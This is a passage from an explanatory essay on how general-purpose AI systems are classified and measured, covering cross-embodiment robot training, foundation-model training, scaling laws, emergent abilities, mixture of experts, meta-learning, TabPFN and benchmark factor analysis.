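| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of 16 | | 63.3 | 63.4 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

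With expert data, joint training made almost no difference. With poor data, it greatly improved results for four of the nine four-legged robots and greatly worsened them for two of the six two-legged ones, while the average barely changed. Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting training updates, which became more common as they added poor data and more kinds of robot. Updating the model for one group of similar robots at a time reduced the conflict and improved results by up to 39.8%. However, the cosine similarity between robots' updates doesn't fully explain which robots did worse. ANYmal B's updates agreed least with those of the other robots on average, yet its score hardly changed.

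Data from other robots are also less useful than data from the robot itself. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results as mixed and reports a new test in simulation. The researchers gave each target robot 50 demonstrations per task and added 3,000 from three other robots. For two targets, this often worked as well as adding 900 demonstrations from the target's own type. It worked significantly worse for a third target, whose gripper was unlike any in the other robots' data. Even these results relied on extra training tasks, such as predicting the gripper's path across the camera image.

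Pretraining on a small amount of mixed data can be worse than no pretraining. On a task where a humanoid robot moves a basket from a bed to a table, *HEX* (2026) reports 53.3% success without pretraining, 0.0% after pretraining on 10–20% of the available data, and 86.7% with the best data mixture.

Researchers disagree about how much the variety of robots in the training data matters. *H-Zero* (2025) found that walking policies worked better on unseen robots after training on more kinds of robot. But in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a model pretrained on one type of robot adapted better to a new arm than a model pretrained on many types, including that arm. These results could both hold if performance depends on whether the data cover the right movements, since adding robots is only one way to cover them. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment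 Transfer* (2026) questions whether a model that improves after training on other robots has learned movements from them or has only learned to ignore irrelevant changes in what the camera sees.

The best evidence that task variety helps comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most varied 20% of the company's robot data from training hurt performance on new short tasks far more than removing a random 20%. Adding lower-quality recordings could make the model worse at folding laundry, but when they labelled each recording with its speed and quality, more data kept helping. The labels let the model distinguish good and bad ways of folding a shirt instead of averaging them.

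π0.7 folded shirts 80% of the time on a large two-armed robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Ten expert human operators, who were also new to folding on that robot, managed 80.6%. Overall, the company reports success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60–80% on unfamiliar ones. These are its own tests, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that in such a large dataset they can't be sure which tasks are truly new. Transfer to a robot that is itself new is harder. In *LAP* (Zha, 2026), a model averaged just over 50% success on robots it had never encountered, about twice as good as the best earlier models.

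Joint training therefore doesn't help every task. It helps most when a robot has little or poor data and the shared data includes useful examples from similar machines. A robot with plenty of good data may gain nothing. Even so, a single general model can perform nearly as well as specialized ones. In *Being-H0.5* (2026), versions tuned for a single robot were best in most categories, but the general version was close behind and sometimes ahead.

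### How developers train a foundation model

Triguero and colleagues use the 2021 definition of foundation models by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, which covers models trained on "broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that can be adapted to "a wide range of downstream tasks", meaning tasks that come after the main training. Large language models usually go through three stages of training: pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

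**Pretraining.** The model reads text and predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text of *T* tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it is 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

Predicting the next word sounds like one narrow task, but the knowledge it takes depends on the text:

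- "The train left at 9:40 and arrived two hours later, at" calls for arithmetic with times.
- "*Der Hund schläft* is German for" calls for translation.
- A half-finished line of computer code calls for the rules of a programming language.
- A review that begins "I walked out after twenty minutes" and ends with a star rating calls for a judgement of sentiment.

The same parameters have to reduce the loss on all of these tasks. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a network can use far fewer parameters if it learns a general method for adding them than if it memorises every answer. But training rewards only good predictions, so the model may instead learn a shortcut that usually works.

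Pretraining is in effect multi-task learning in which nobody wrote the list of tasks. Each task's weight depends on how often its kind of text appears in the data. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, then arithmetic has a weight of 0.00001, and developers can raise it by adding more mathematics. Tasks can also interfere with one another. When Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook AI added more languages to a model of fixed size in 2020, languages with little text of their own benefited at first, but past a certain point overall performance fell. Making the model larger eased the problem.

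The benefit of size is fairly regular. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and in 2022 fitted their results with a *scaling law*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- *N* is now the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimated it at 1.69.
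- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, with *A* about 406 and α about 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data, with *B* about 411 and β about 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%. Each doubling therefore helps less than the one before, and adding parameters can't make up for a lack of data. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, found errors in the estimated constants and recalculated them, but kept the same formula.

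**Instruction tuning.** A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on many examples of instructions with good responses. In 2021, Jason Wei, Maarten Bosma and colleagues at Google tested whether this also helps with types of task left out of the tuning. They tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets, leaving out every dataset of the type they planned to test, such as translation. The tuned model followed instructions for that type much better than the original did. The same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen types of task, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

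**Reinforcement learning.** The model now writes whole answers, and either a reward model or an automatic check of a mathematical result or a program scores each one. In simplified form, training maximises

average score − c · (distance from the starting model)

The second term discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well, and *c* sets its strength. Developers add this stage to address a weakness of imitation that is easiest to see in robots. *Qwen-VLA* explains that a robot that imitates demonstrations well may still make a small mistake, reach a position that no demonstration covered, and fail from there. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome of the robot's own actions, so the robot can also learn to recover.

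### Why one is closed-world and the other open-world

A multi-task model has a separate loss for each task, so developers must know the tasks before training begins. Triguero and colleagues therefore describe multi-task learning as typically closed-world. Developers can pretrain a foundation model without knowing what people will use it for. The user supplies the task later, through fine-tuning or by describing it in the input (in-context learning). Because foundation models are designed to handle new tasks, the taxonomy classifies them as inherently open-world.

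Multi-task models and foundation models differ in their data and intended use, but their networks can be identical. Gato predicted tokens much as a language model does, and with fine-tuning it could take on a few tasks it hadn't been trained on. Triguero and colleagues accept that pretraining followed by fine-tuning can make a multi-task model open-world. Training on a long enough list of tasks also starts to have the same effect as training on broad data. Google's instruction tuning used a fixed list of datasets, but it also improved performance on types of task that weren't on the list.

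Triguero and colleagues also say that a foundation model needs enough good data to adapt to a new task. That describes fine-tuning, but large language models now do many new tasks from a written instruction alone. Very broad training data also blurs the boundary, because it makes it hard to know whether a task is new to the model. Physical Intelligence had this problem with robots, and it is worse for models trained on a large part of the internet.

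### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

The scaling law predicts a model's average loss, which falls smoothly, but not when the model will be able to do a particular task. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' results. In one example, GPT-3 models scored almost nothing on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. Such jumps would matter for safety as well as usefulness, because a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

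Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and only a perfect answer counts. The chance of success is then p⁵:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
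|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model may improve steadily on each digit of an answer while its score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores became a smooth curve. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, and they produced similar jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

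This explains many of the examples, but people often need the whole answer to be right, so a jump from 3% to 59% is a real improvement for anyone who wants to use the result. A smooth curve drawn afterwards also doesn't prove that anyone could have forecast the ability.

Later research has narrowed the dispute without ending it. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even when scoring gave partial credit. Models of different sizes but the same loss did about equally well, so size wasn't the cause. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task to predict when larger models could do it without fine-tuning. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated training from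 different random starting points and found that some models learned a skill while others of the same size did not. Training only one model at each size could therefore show a sudden jump even if the chance of learning the skill rose gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that a sudden jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. But forecasts of particular abilities are still much less reliable than forecasts of loss, so Wei and colleagues' practical concern remains.

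Ai and colleagues use "emergent" in another sense, for skills that carry over to a robot that never had training data for them. The dispute doesn't affect this sense, because a model can acquire such a skill gradually and it would still count. This sense is also closer to competence without specific training, which Triguero and colleagues describe as the mark of general-purpose AI.

### Mixture of experts

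By the scaling law, more parameters reduce the loss, but in an ordinary network every token passes through all of them, which makes large models expensive to run. A *mixture-of-experts* network avoids this by using only some of its parameters for each token. In many of its layers, several parallel blocks called experts replace a single large block. A small component called the router gives each expert a score for the current token, and only the top *k* experts do any work:

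y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the top *k* experts

Here *x* is the layer's input for that token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and gᵢ(x) is its share of the result. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* is 2. The network runs the first two, rescales their scores to add up to 1, and combines their outputs with shares of 0.625 and 0.375. The other two experts use no computation. DeepSeek's R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the computer still has to keep all of them in memory.

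Experts can also reduce interference, because tokens sent to different experts update different parameters. This works only if the router spreads tokens across the experts. If it favours a few experts early on, those experts get more training, which makes the router favour them even more. Developers therefore usually add a term to the loss, or adjust the router's scores, to keep the load balanced.

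The experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't usually correspond to subjects such as law or medicine, despite their name. In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues at the French company Mistral AI looked for such a pattern in their Mixtral model and found no obvious division by topic. The router's choices seemed to depend more on grammar and the form of the text. These choices also vary by token and layer, so many different experts may contribute to one sentence.

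A mixture of experts is one model in the taxonomy's sense because its router and experts learn together by minimising the same loss, and an expert can't do a task by itself. Each expert only transforms numbers inside a layer. A program that sent legal questions to one complete language model and medical questions to another would belong under cooperative learning in the AI-powered branch, because each model could work alone.

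## Learning to learn and other cases that fit both branches

Learning to learn, or *meta-learning*, is harder to classify than a mixture of experts. Triguero and colleagues put it in the AI-powered branch because they see it as using two models, a meta-learning model that extracts knowledge from many tasks and a base model that uses that knowledge to learn a new task. In the best-known method, however, the two models are the same network.

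### MAML

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017. MAML looks for starting parameters from which ordinary training works quickly. If θ is the starting point and α the step size, one training step on task *i* gives

θᵢ′ = θ − α · ∇Lᵢ(θ)

where ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. MAML picks the θ that makes the losses after this step as small as possible:

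θ* = argmin over θ of L₁(θ₁′) + … + L_N(θ_N′)

Joint training, as in multi-task learning, minimises L₁(θ) + … + L_N(θ) and takes no account of the step.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the losses on two tasks are θ² and 2(θ − 1)², and α is 0.25. The gradient for task 1 is 2θ, so a step moves θ to θ/2 and leaves a loss of θ²/4. The gradient for task 2 is 4(θ − 1), so a step subtracts exactly θ − 1 and lands on 1, where the loss is zero, from any starting point. MAML therefore only has to worry about task 1, and it starts at 0:

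| Method | Start | Losses before the step | Losses after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 2/3 | 4/9 and 2/9 | 1/9 and 0 |
| MAML | 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Before the step, MAML's total loss is three times that of joint training, so its starting point would make a poor finished model. MAML's advantage depends on how much training follows. With a step size of 0.1, the best start is about 0.53, and it approaches 2/3 as the steps get smaller. Extra steps help joint training catch up, since each one cuts its remaining loss on task 1 to a quarter, so MAML is most useful when a new task allows very little training.

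With a real network, the program draws a batch of tasks and splits each task's examples in two. It takes the step using one half, measures the loss on the other, and adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The exact adjustment requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of computation, so developers often use an approximation that leaves it out.

### Meta-learning against plain pretraining

For several years, researchers compared these methods mainly on image classification. They gave a network one or five labelled pictures from each of five unfamiliar categories, then tested how well it sorted new pictures into those categories.

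Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues (2020) asked what MAML's network learned during the short training on a new task. They froze every layer except the last during that training and found that accuracy hardly changed. A simplified method that only ever adapted the last layer did about as well as MAML. This suggests that on these tests, most of the benefit came from the earlier layers, which already detected *features*, or properties of a picture, that suited the new tasks.

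If good features are enough, the special training may be unnecessary. Yonglong Tian and colleagues (2020) merged all the training tasks into one large classification problem and trained a network on it in the ordinary way. They then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to the few examples of each new task. This beat the best meta-learning methods of the time on the standard benchmarks.

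Brando Miranda and colleagues (2023) compared pretraining and MAML more carefully. They used the same architecture and optimiser for both, trained every model until it stopped improving, and tested 21 benchmarks. On average, pretraining did better when the tasks in a benchmark resembled one another, and MAML did better when the tasks were more diverse. But the average difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the better method would score higher in at most about 56% of random pairings of one result from each method. The choice of method mattered little on these benchmarks, and the earlier claim that pretraining always does better was too strong.

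### In-context learning

Large language models can learn from examples in their input without a training step. If a user enters three labelled film reviews followed by an unlabelled one, the model will usually label the fourth. In the 2020 paper on GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described this as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and an inner loop that takes place while the model reads its input. Nobody designs the inner loop, but it can arise because ordinary text is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns whose early entries help predict the later ones.

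It may seem odd that a network could learn without changing its parameters, but a small calculation shows how. Take a model that predicts *w* · *x*, starting from *w* = 0, and examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. One gradient step of size η on half the squared error gives *w* = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input *x* is

η · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, compute weighted sums of this kind through *attention*, a mechanism that combines information from different parts of their input. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. Training *w* would give the same answer, because *w* would become 2, and 2 × 3 = 6.

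Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that a simplified attention layer can do this calculation, and that small networks trained on such problems learned nearly the same solution. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on random linear functions. Given examples of a new function, the transformers predicted almost as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

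Evidence from full-size language models is more mixed. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance barely fell on a range of tasks. The models must have been using the examples mainly to recognise the type of task and the answer format, which they already knew from pretraining. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels, so that "positive" meant negative. Small models mostly ignored the swap, but large ones followed it, which they could only do by learning from the examples. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a real language model and found that they behaved differently.

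Memorisation can also look like learning. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised ones. It cites work by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues showing that some strong results on tables with few examples can't be distinguished from memorisation of benchmark data.

The kind of behaviour that appears seems to depend on the number of training tasks. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on varying numbers of regression problems. Transformers trained on few problems treated each new problem as if it had to be one they had seen in training. Those trained on more than a certain number could solve unfamiliar problems. AutoML-Zero showed a similar contrast between searches over one task and searches over many.

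There is therefore a good case for calling in-context learning a form of meta-learning, at least for larger models. The claim that these models run gradient descent internally is much weaker. Either way, a single network trained on a single loss now serves as both the base model and the meta-learning model.

### TabPFN

The survey includes another such network without naming it. When discussing automated algorithm selection, Triguero and colleagues mention a transformer that classifies data "without designing explicitly a machine learning pipeline". This is TabPFN (their reference 49), short for "tabular prior-data fitted network", which Noah Hollmann and colleagues first released in 2022. Triguero and colleagues present it as an alternative to searching for the best pipeline, but they discuss it in the AI-powered branch alongside the programs that do this searching.

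AutoML programs such as auto-sklearn train and compare many models for each new table. TabPFN is a single network that takes in the whole table, including the labelled rows, and fills in the missing labels in one pass. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature*, describe the second version. Its pretraining used about 100 million artificial tables, which a program made as follows:

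1. Draw a random diagram of causes and effects, with arrows between its points.
2. Give each arrow a random rule, such as a small neural network with random weights, a decision tree, or a step that turns numbers into categories.
3. Feed random numbers into the starting points and pass them along the arrows, adding noise at each one. Each pass makes one row.
4. Pick some points as the columns and another as the label.
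5. Add typical defects of real data, such as missing values.

The network sees some rows with their labels and has to predict the labels of the others. If D stands for the labelled rows, *x* for a new row and *y* for its hidden label, training minimises the average over all the artificial tables of

−log q_θ(y | x, D)

where q_θ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A network that did this perfectly would consider every kind of table that the generator can make and weight each kind by how well it fits D. Statisticians call this Bayesian prediction, and the generator supplies the *prior*, meaning the assumptions made before seeing any data.

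Suppose every artificial table has two yes-or-no columns, A and B. In half of the tables the label matches A 90% of the time, and in the other half it matches B 90% of the time. A user's table has one labelled row, in which A and B disagree and the label matches A. The table is then 90% likely to be of the first kind. For a new row with "yes" in A and "no" in B, the ideal probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. With three such labelled rows, the ideal probability rises to about 90%. TabPFN learns to approximate these probabilities without explicitly working through the steps, because they give the lowest average loss.

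This has the same two loops as MAML. The outer loop runs over millions of tables, and in the inner loop the model reads the labelled rows instead of training on them. Pretraining took two weeks on eight ordinary graphics cards, and users don't have to repeat it.

### The contest with AutoML

For the *Nature* paper, the team tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets (regression means predicting a number). None had more than 10,000 rows, 500 columns or 10 classes. The competitors were standard methods, with up to four hours of tuning on each dataset, and AutoGluon, an AutoML system that tunes many kinds of model and combines them. On each dataset, the best result scored 1 and the worst scored 0. The averages for classification were:

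| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees), default settings | 0.752 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.822 |
| AutoGluon, up to four hours | 0.914 |
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 |
| TabPFN, tuned and combined | 0.971 |

With its default settings, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average. The lead over AutoGluon is hard to translate into accuracy, because the scale runs from the worst method to the best on each dataset, so even small differences can look large. For regression, Hollmann and colleagues claim a win over AutoGluon only for a version that applies AutoML to TabPFN, spending five minutes tuning several copies and merging their predictions.

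TabPFN's fast training also comes with slower prediction. On a dataset with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. Storing the results of processing the labelled rows makes TabPFN's later predictions much faster.

*TabArena*, a continually updated public benchmark, allows a broader comparison. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represented real prediction problems. At launch, pretrained models for tables did best on small datasets, even without tuning, but systems that combined different kinds of model did best overall.

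The pretrained models have since moved ahead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the company that now develops TabPFN, puts the September 2026 version 130 points above AutoGluon's strongest setting on TabArena, in a fifth of the time. These are Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 130 points therefore corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. The company reported this result itself, and the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two approaches, because AutoGluon's developers included an earlier version of TabPFN among the models that setting combines when they introduced it in 2025.

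### Limits of size and data type

The size of table that TabPFN can handle has grown quickly:

| Version | Date | Most rows | Most columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| 3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that these limits are soft. The row for version 3 gives the sizes at which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports leading results, while the row for version 3.5 gives the sizes the model accepts. *TabPFN-3* also gives 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns.

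Version 2 kept a separate representation of every cell, which became impractical for large tables. Version 3 first compresses each row into a single list of numbers, so the computation needed to compare rows no longer depends on the number of columns. It then classifies a new row by taking a weighted vote among the labelled rows. If three labelled emails get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third are spam, the probability of spam is 70%. Version 3 still compares every labelled row with every other, so for very large tables, doubling the rows roughly quadruples the time.

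TabArena can't show how well this works at a million rows. Only 2 of its 51 datasets have more than 100,000 rows, according to *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a rival model. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeyondArena, a harder benchmark of 142 datasets. It includes large tables and two kinds of task that are common in practice. In *temporal* tasks, the model must predict later events from earlier ones. In *grouped* tasks, it must make predictions for a source that supplied no training rows, such as a new hospital.

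Pretrained models clearly won on half of the datasets, matched the best conventional method on another 20%, and lost on the rest. After the team allowed for overlaps between categories, only having more than 100,000 training rows or having grouped data predicted that the pretrained models would do worse. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes the results unfavourable to pretrained models more convincing. The team tried only 25 random configurations when tuning each conventional method, so more tuning might have improved those methods' results.

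Prior Labs then changed its table generator to produce more grouped data, more columns and columns with many categories. The company reports that version 3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned conventional networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large datasets. In some grouped tasks, Prior Labs also told its model which group each row belonged to, which differs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure. The change to the generator shows that TabPFN's range depends on which tables people think to simulate.

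In medicine, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) titled their study *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. By contrast, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applied versions 3 and 3.5 to materials such as explosives, apparently for the first time. The model needed no further training and took a fraction of the time required to tune and fit a standard method. Such work is open-world in the survey's sense.

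TabPFN also handles some data that doesn't start as a table of numbers. Version 3.5 accepts dates and text, though it relies on other software to turn images into numbers. With no extra training on time series, it beat a version of TabPFN 3 specialised for forecasting them. Rezaee attributes this kind of transfer more to the wide range of artificial tasks in pretraining than to a design specific to tables. But the network still predicts one column from others, so a person has to turn the problem into a table and choose which column to predict. TabPFN can't write an email or control a robot.

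### Three ways to draw the line

The survey's own test, whether a method as first conceived needs an additional AI, works for research fields but is less helpful for finished systems, which often combine several methods. We could instead count the models involved in training, count the models in use, or ask whether the system would stay general if its developers removed the second AI. Here is how each approach applies to five difficult cases:

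| System | Models in training | Models in use | Generality without the second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | One, plus a table generator | One | No second AI, unless the generator counts |
| Chatbot trained on AI feedback | At least two | One | Mostly survives |
| Distilled language model | Two | One | Survives if the student had its own broad pretraining |
| Mixture of experts | One | One | No second AI |
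| Agent made of one model in a scaffold written by people | One | One | No second AI |

If systems are classified by the number of models in use, all five belong in the single-model branch. So would a loan classifier built by auto-sklearn, because auto-sklearn finishes its search before anyone uses the classifier. This count does distinguish systems such as HuggingGPT, in which a language model passes work to specialist models, but it doesn't take training into account.

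Counting the models used in training has the opposite problem. Developers commonly train chatbots with a separate reward model, even when people make all the comparisons. Nearly all of these chatbots would then belong in the AI-powered branch, and the single-model branch would lose its best-known examples.

The removal test sorts the cases best because it shows what the second AI contributes. If people replaced the AI judge that gives a chatbot feedback, the chatbot might behave differently, but it would keep the broad knowledge it gained in pretraining, so it belongs in the single-model branch. Without its search program, auto-sklearn would be a collection of learning methods that a person had to choose from and tune, so it belongs in the AI-powered branch.

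Tian and colleagues effectively ran the removal test on meta-learning for images. They removed the outer loop, trained one network in the ordinary way, and still got good results on new kinds of object. On that evidence, the second "model" in MAML wasn't necessary for generality, and the method could equally belong in the single-model branch.

Which branch a distilled model fits can be a matter of degree. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model had broad abilities before it learned from R1's worked solutions, which mainly improved its reasoning. A student trained from scratch on a teacher's text would get almost all its abilities from the teacher. Distillation can also remove generality. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a tool that converts the model into a small network or a set of decision trees, which is much faster but only works for the table it was made for.

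These cases are easy to mix up, and the survey does so in its own example of AI feedback. Triguero and colleagues mistakenly write that a GPT model replaced people in reinforcement learning for the chatbot Vicuna. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned an existing model on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, which makes Vicuna a distilled model. They used GPT-4 only to evaluate the result.

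The removal test has practical weaknesses too. Developers rarely build a second version of a large model to test the effect of removing one ingredient, so the answer is often an estimate. The answer also depends on what replaces the missing AI. With enough money, people could easily replace a judge model that ranks answers, but they couldn't hand-write all the worked solutions that a teacher model produces in bulk. Outsiders also sometimes lack the information to apply the test. For example, Prior Labs sells a "Thinking" version of TabPFN that uses more computation on each table. The company says this version uses no other model, but it keeps the method secret.

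More fundamentally, the test needs a definition of AI, because TabPFN's classification depends on whether its table generator counts as one. The generator contains neural networks and decision trees, but their settings are random and it learns nothing. If the generator is an AI, TabPFN belongs firmly in the AI-powered branch, since removing the generator would leave TabPFN with no training data and no abilities. If the generator is only a program for making data, TabPFN is a single model. The second reading is more natural, but the survey's broad use of "AI" would allow the first.

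## What broader competence means and how it is measured

The removal test only works if we can tell how general a system is. "More general" can mean at least four things:

- the system does more tasks;
- it scores higher on the same tasks;
- it succeeds at tasks unlike its training data;
- it needs less data or effort to learn a new task.

François Chollet argued for the fourth meaning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A high score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense, because developers can achieve such a score with enough training data.

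A system can improve in one sense but not in another. Gato could do far more than a network trained only on Atari games, but it played those games worse. TabPFN handles a new table in seconds, but it only predicts a column. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

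Counting the tasks a system can do is difficult. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* considers using O*NET, a US database of occupations, which lists about 19,500 tasks or 300 broader activities. The longer list treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. One proposal for EU law would have called a system general-purpose if it could do roughly ten tasks from an official list, so the result would have depended on how finely the list divided the work. A count also needs a minimum standard of performance, because even a crude autocomplete program can in theory write a whole report.

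### The common factor in benchmark scores

A spam filter can be tested on new emails, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that a general-purpose model has no such obvious test. Evaluators therefore use benchmarks, which are collections of questions meant to represent broad abilities. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects as for those in the same subject.

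*Factor analysis*, a method from intelligence testing, looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce such correlations. With one common factor, model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* is

score = λ_b · g_m + s_mb

Here g_m is the model's level on the general factor, λ_b (the *loading*) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and s_mb is the part of the score the factor doesn't explain. If we scale the scores and the factor to have a variance of 1, the factor explains a fraction λ_b² of the variance in a benchmark's scores, and two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

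*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied a related method to a different set of benchmarks and found a main component that explained about half of the variation. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that are good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

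The remainder is partly systematic. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied how over 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks, and preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor. They also scored higher on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but size made little difference to the other specific factors. Models set up for chat-style instructions scored far higher on the instruction-following factor. They seemed to score lower on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, but that estimate was much less reliable.

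A common factor describes a population of models and doesn't show that any one model has a single ability that it applies to everything. If richer developers buy more data for each of mathematics, programming and translation, scores in all three will rise together even if practice in one subject never helps with another. Epoch AI's post calls this the "contingent" explanation. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability improves everything. AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation because it played Go better than any human and did nothing else. Early language models fit the deep one because they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks after training only to predict text. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

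The choice of models also affects the correlations. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so benchmarks correlate more strongly across them than across models of the same age.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures so much, it is reasonable to put models on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

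expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three from all the results together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope α_b of 0.1, and model A scores 90% on one and 50% on the other. The second benchmark is then 22 points harder. If model B was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 73%, it is 10 points more capable than A and should score about 96% on the easier one.

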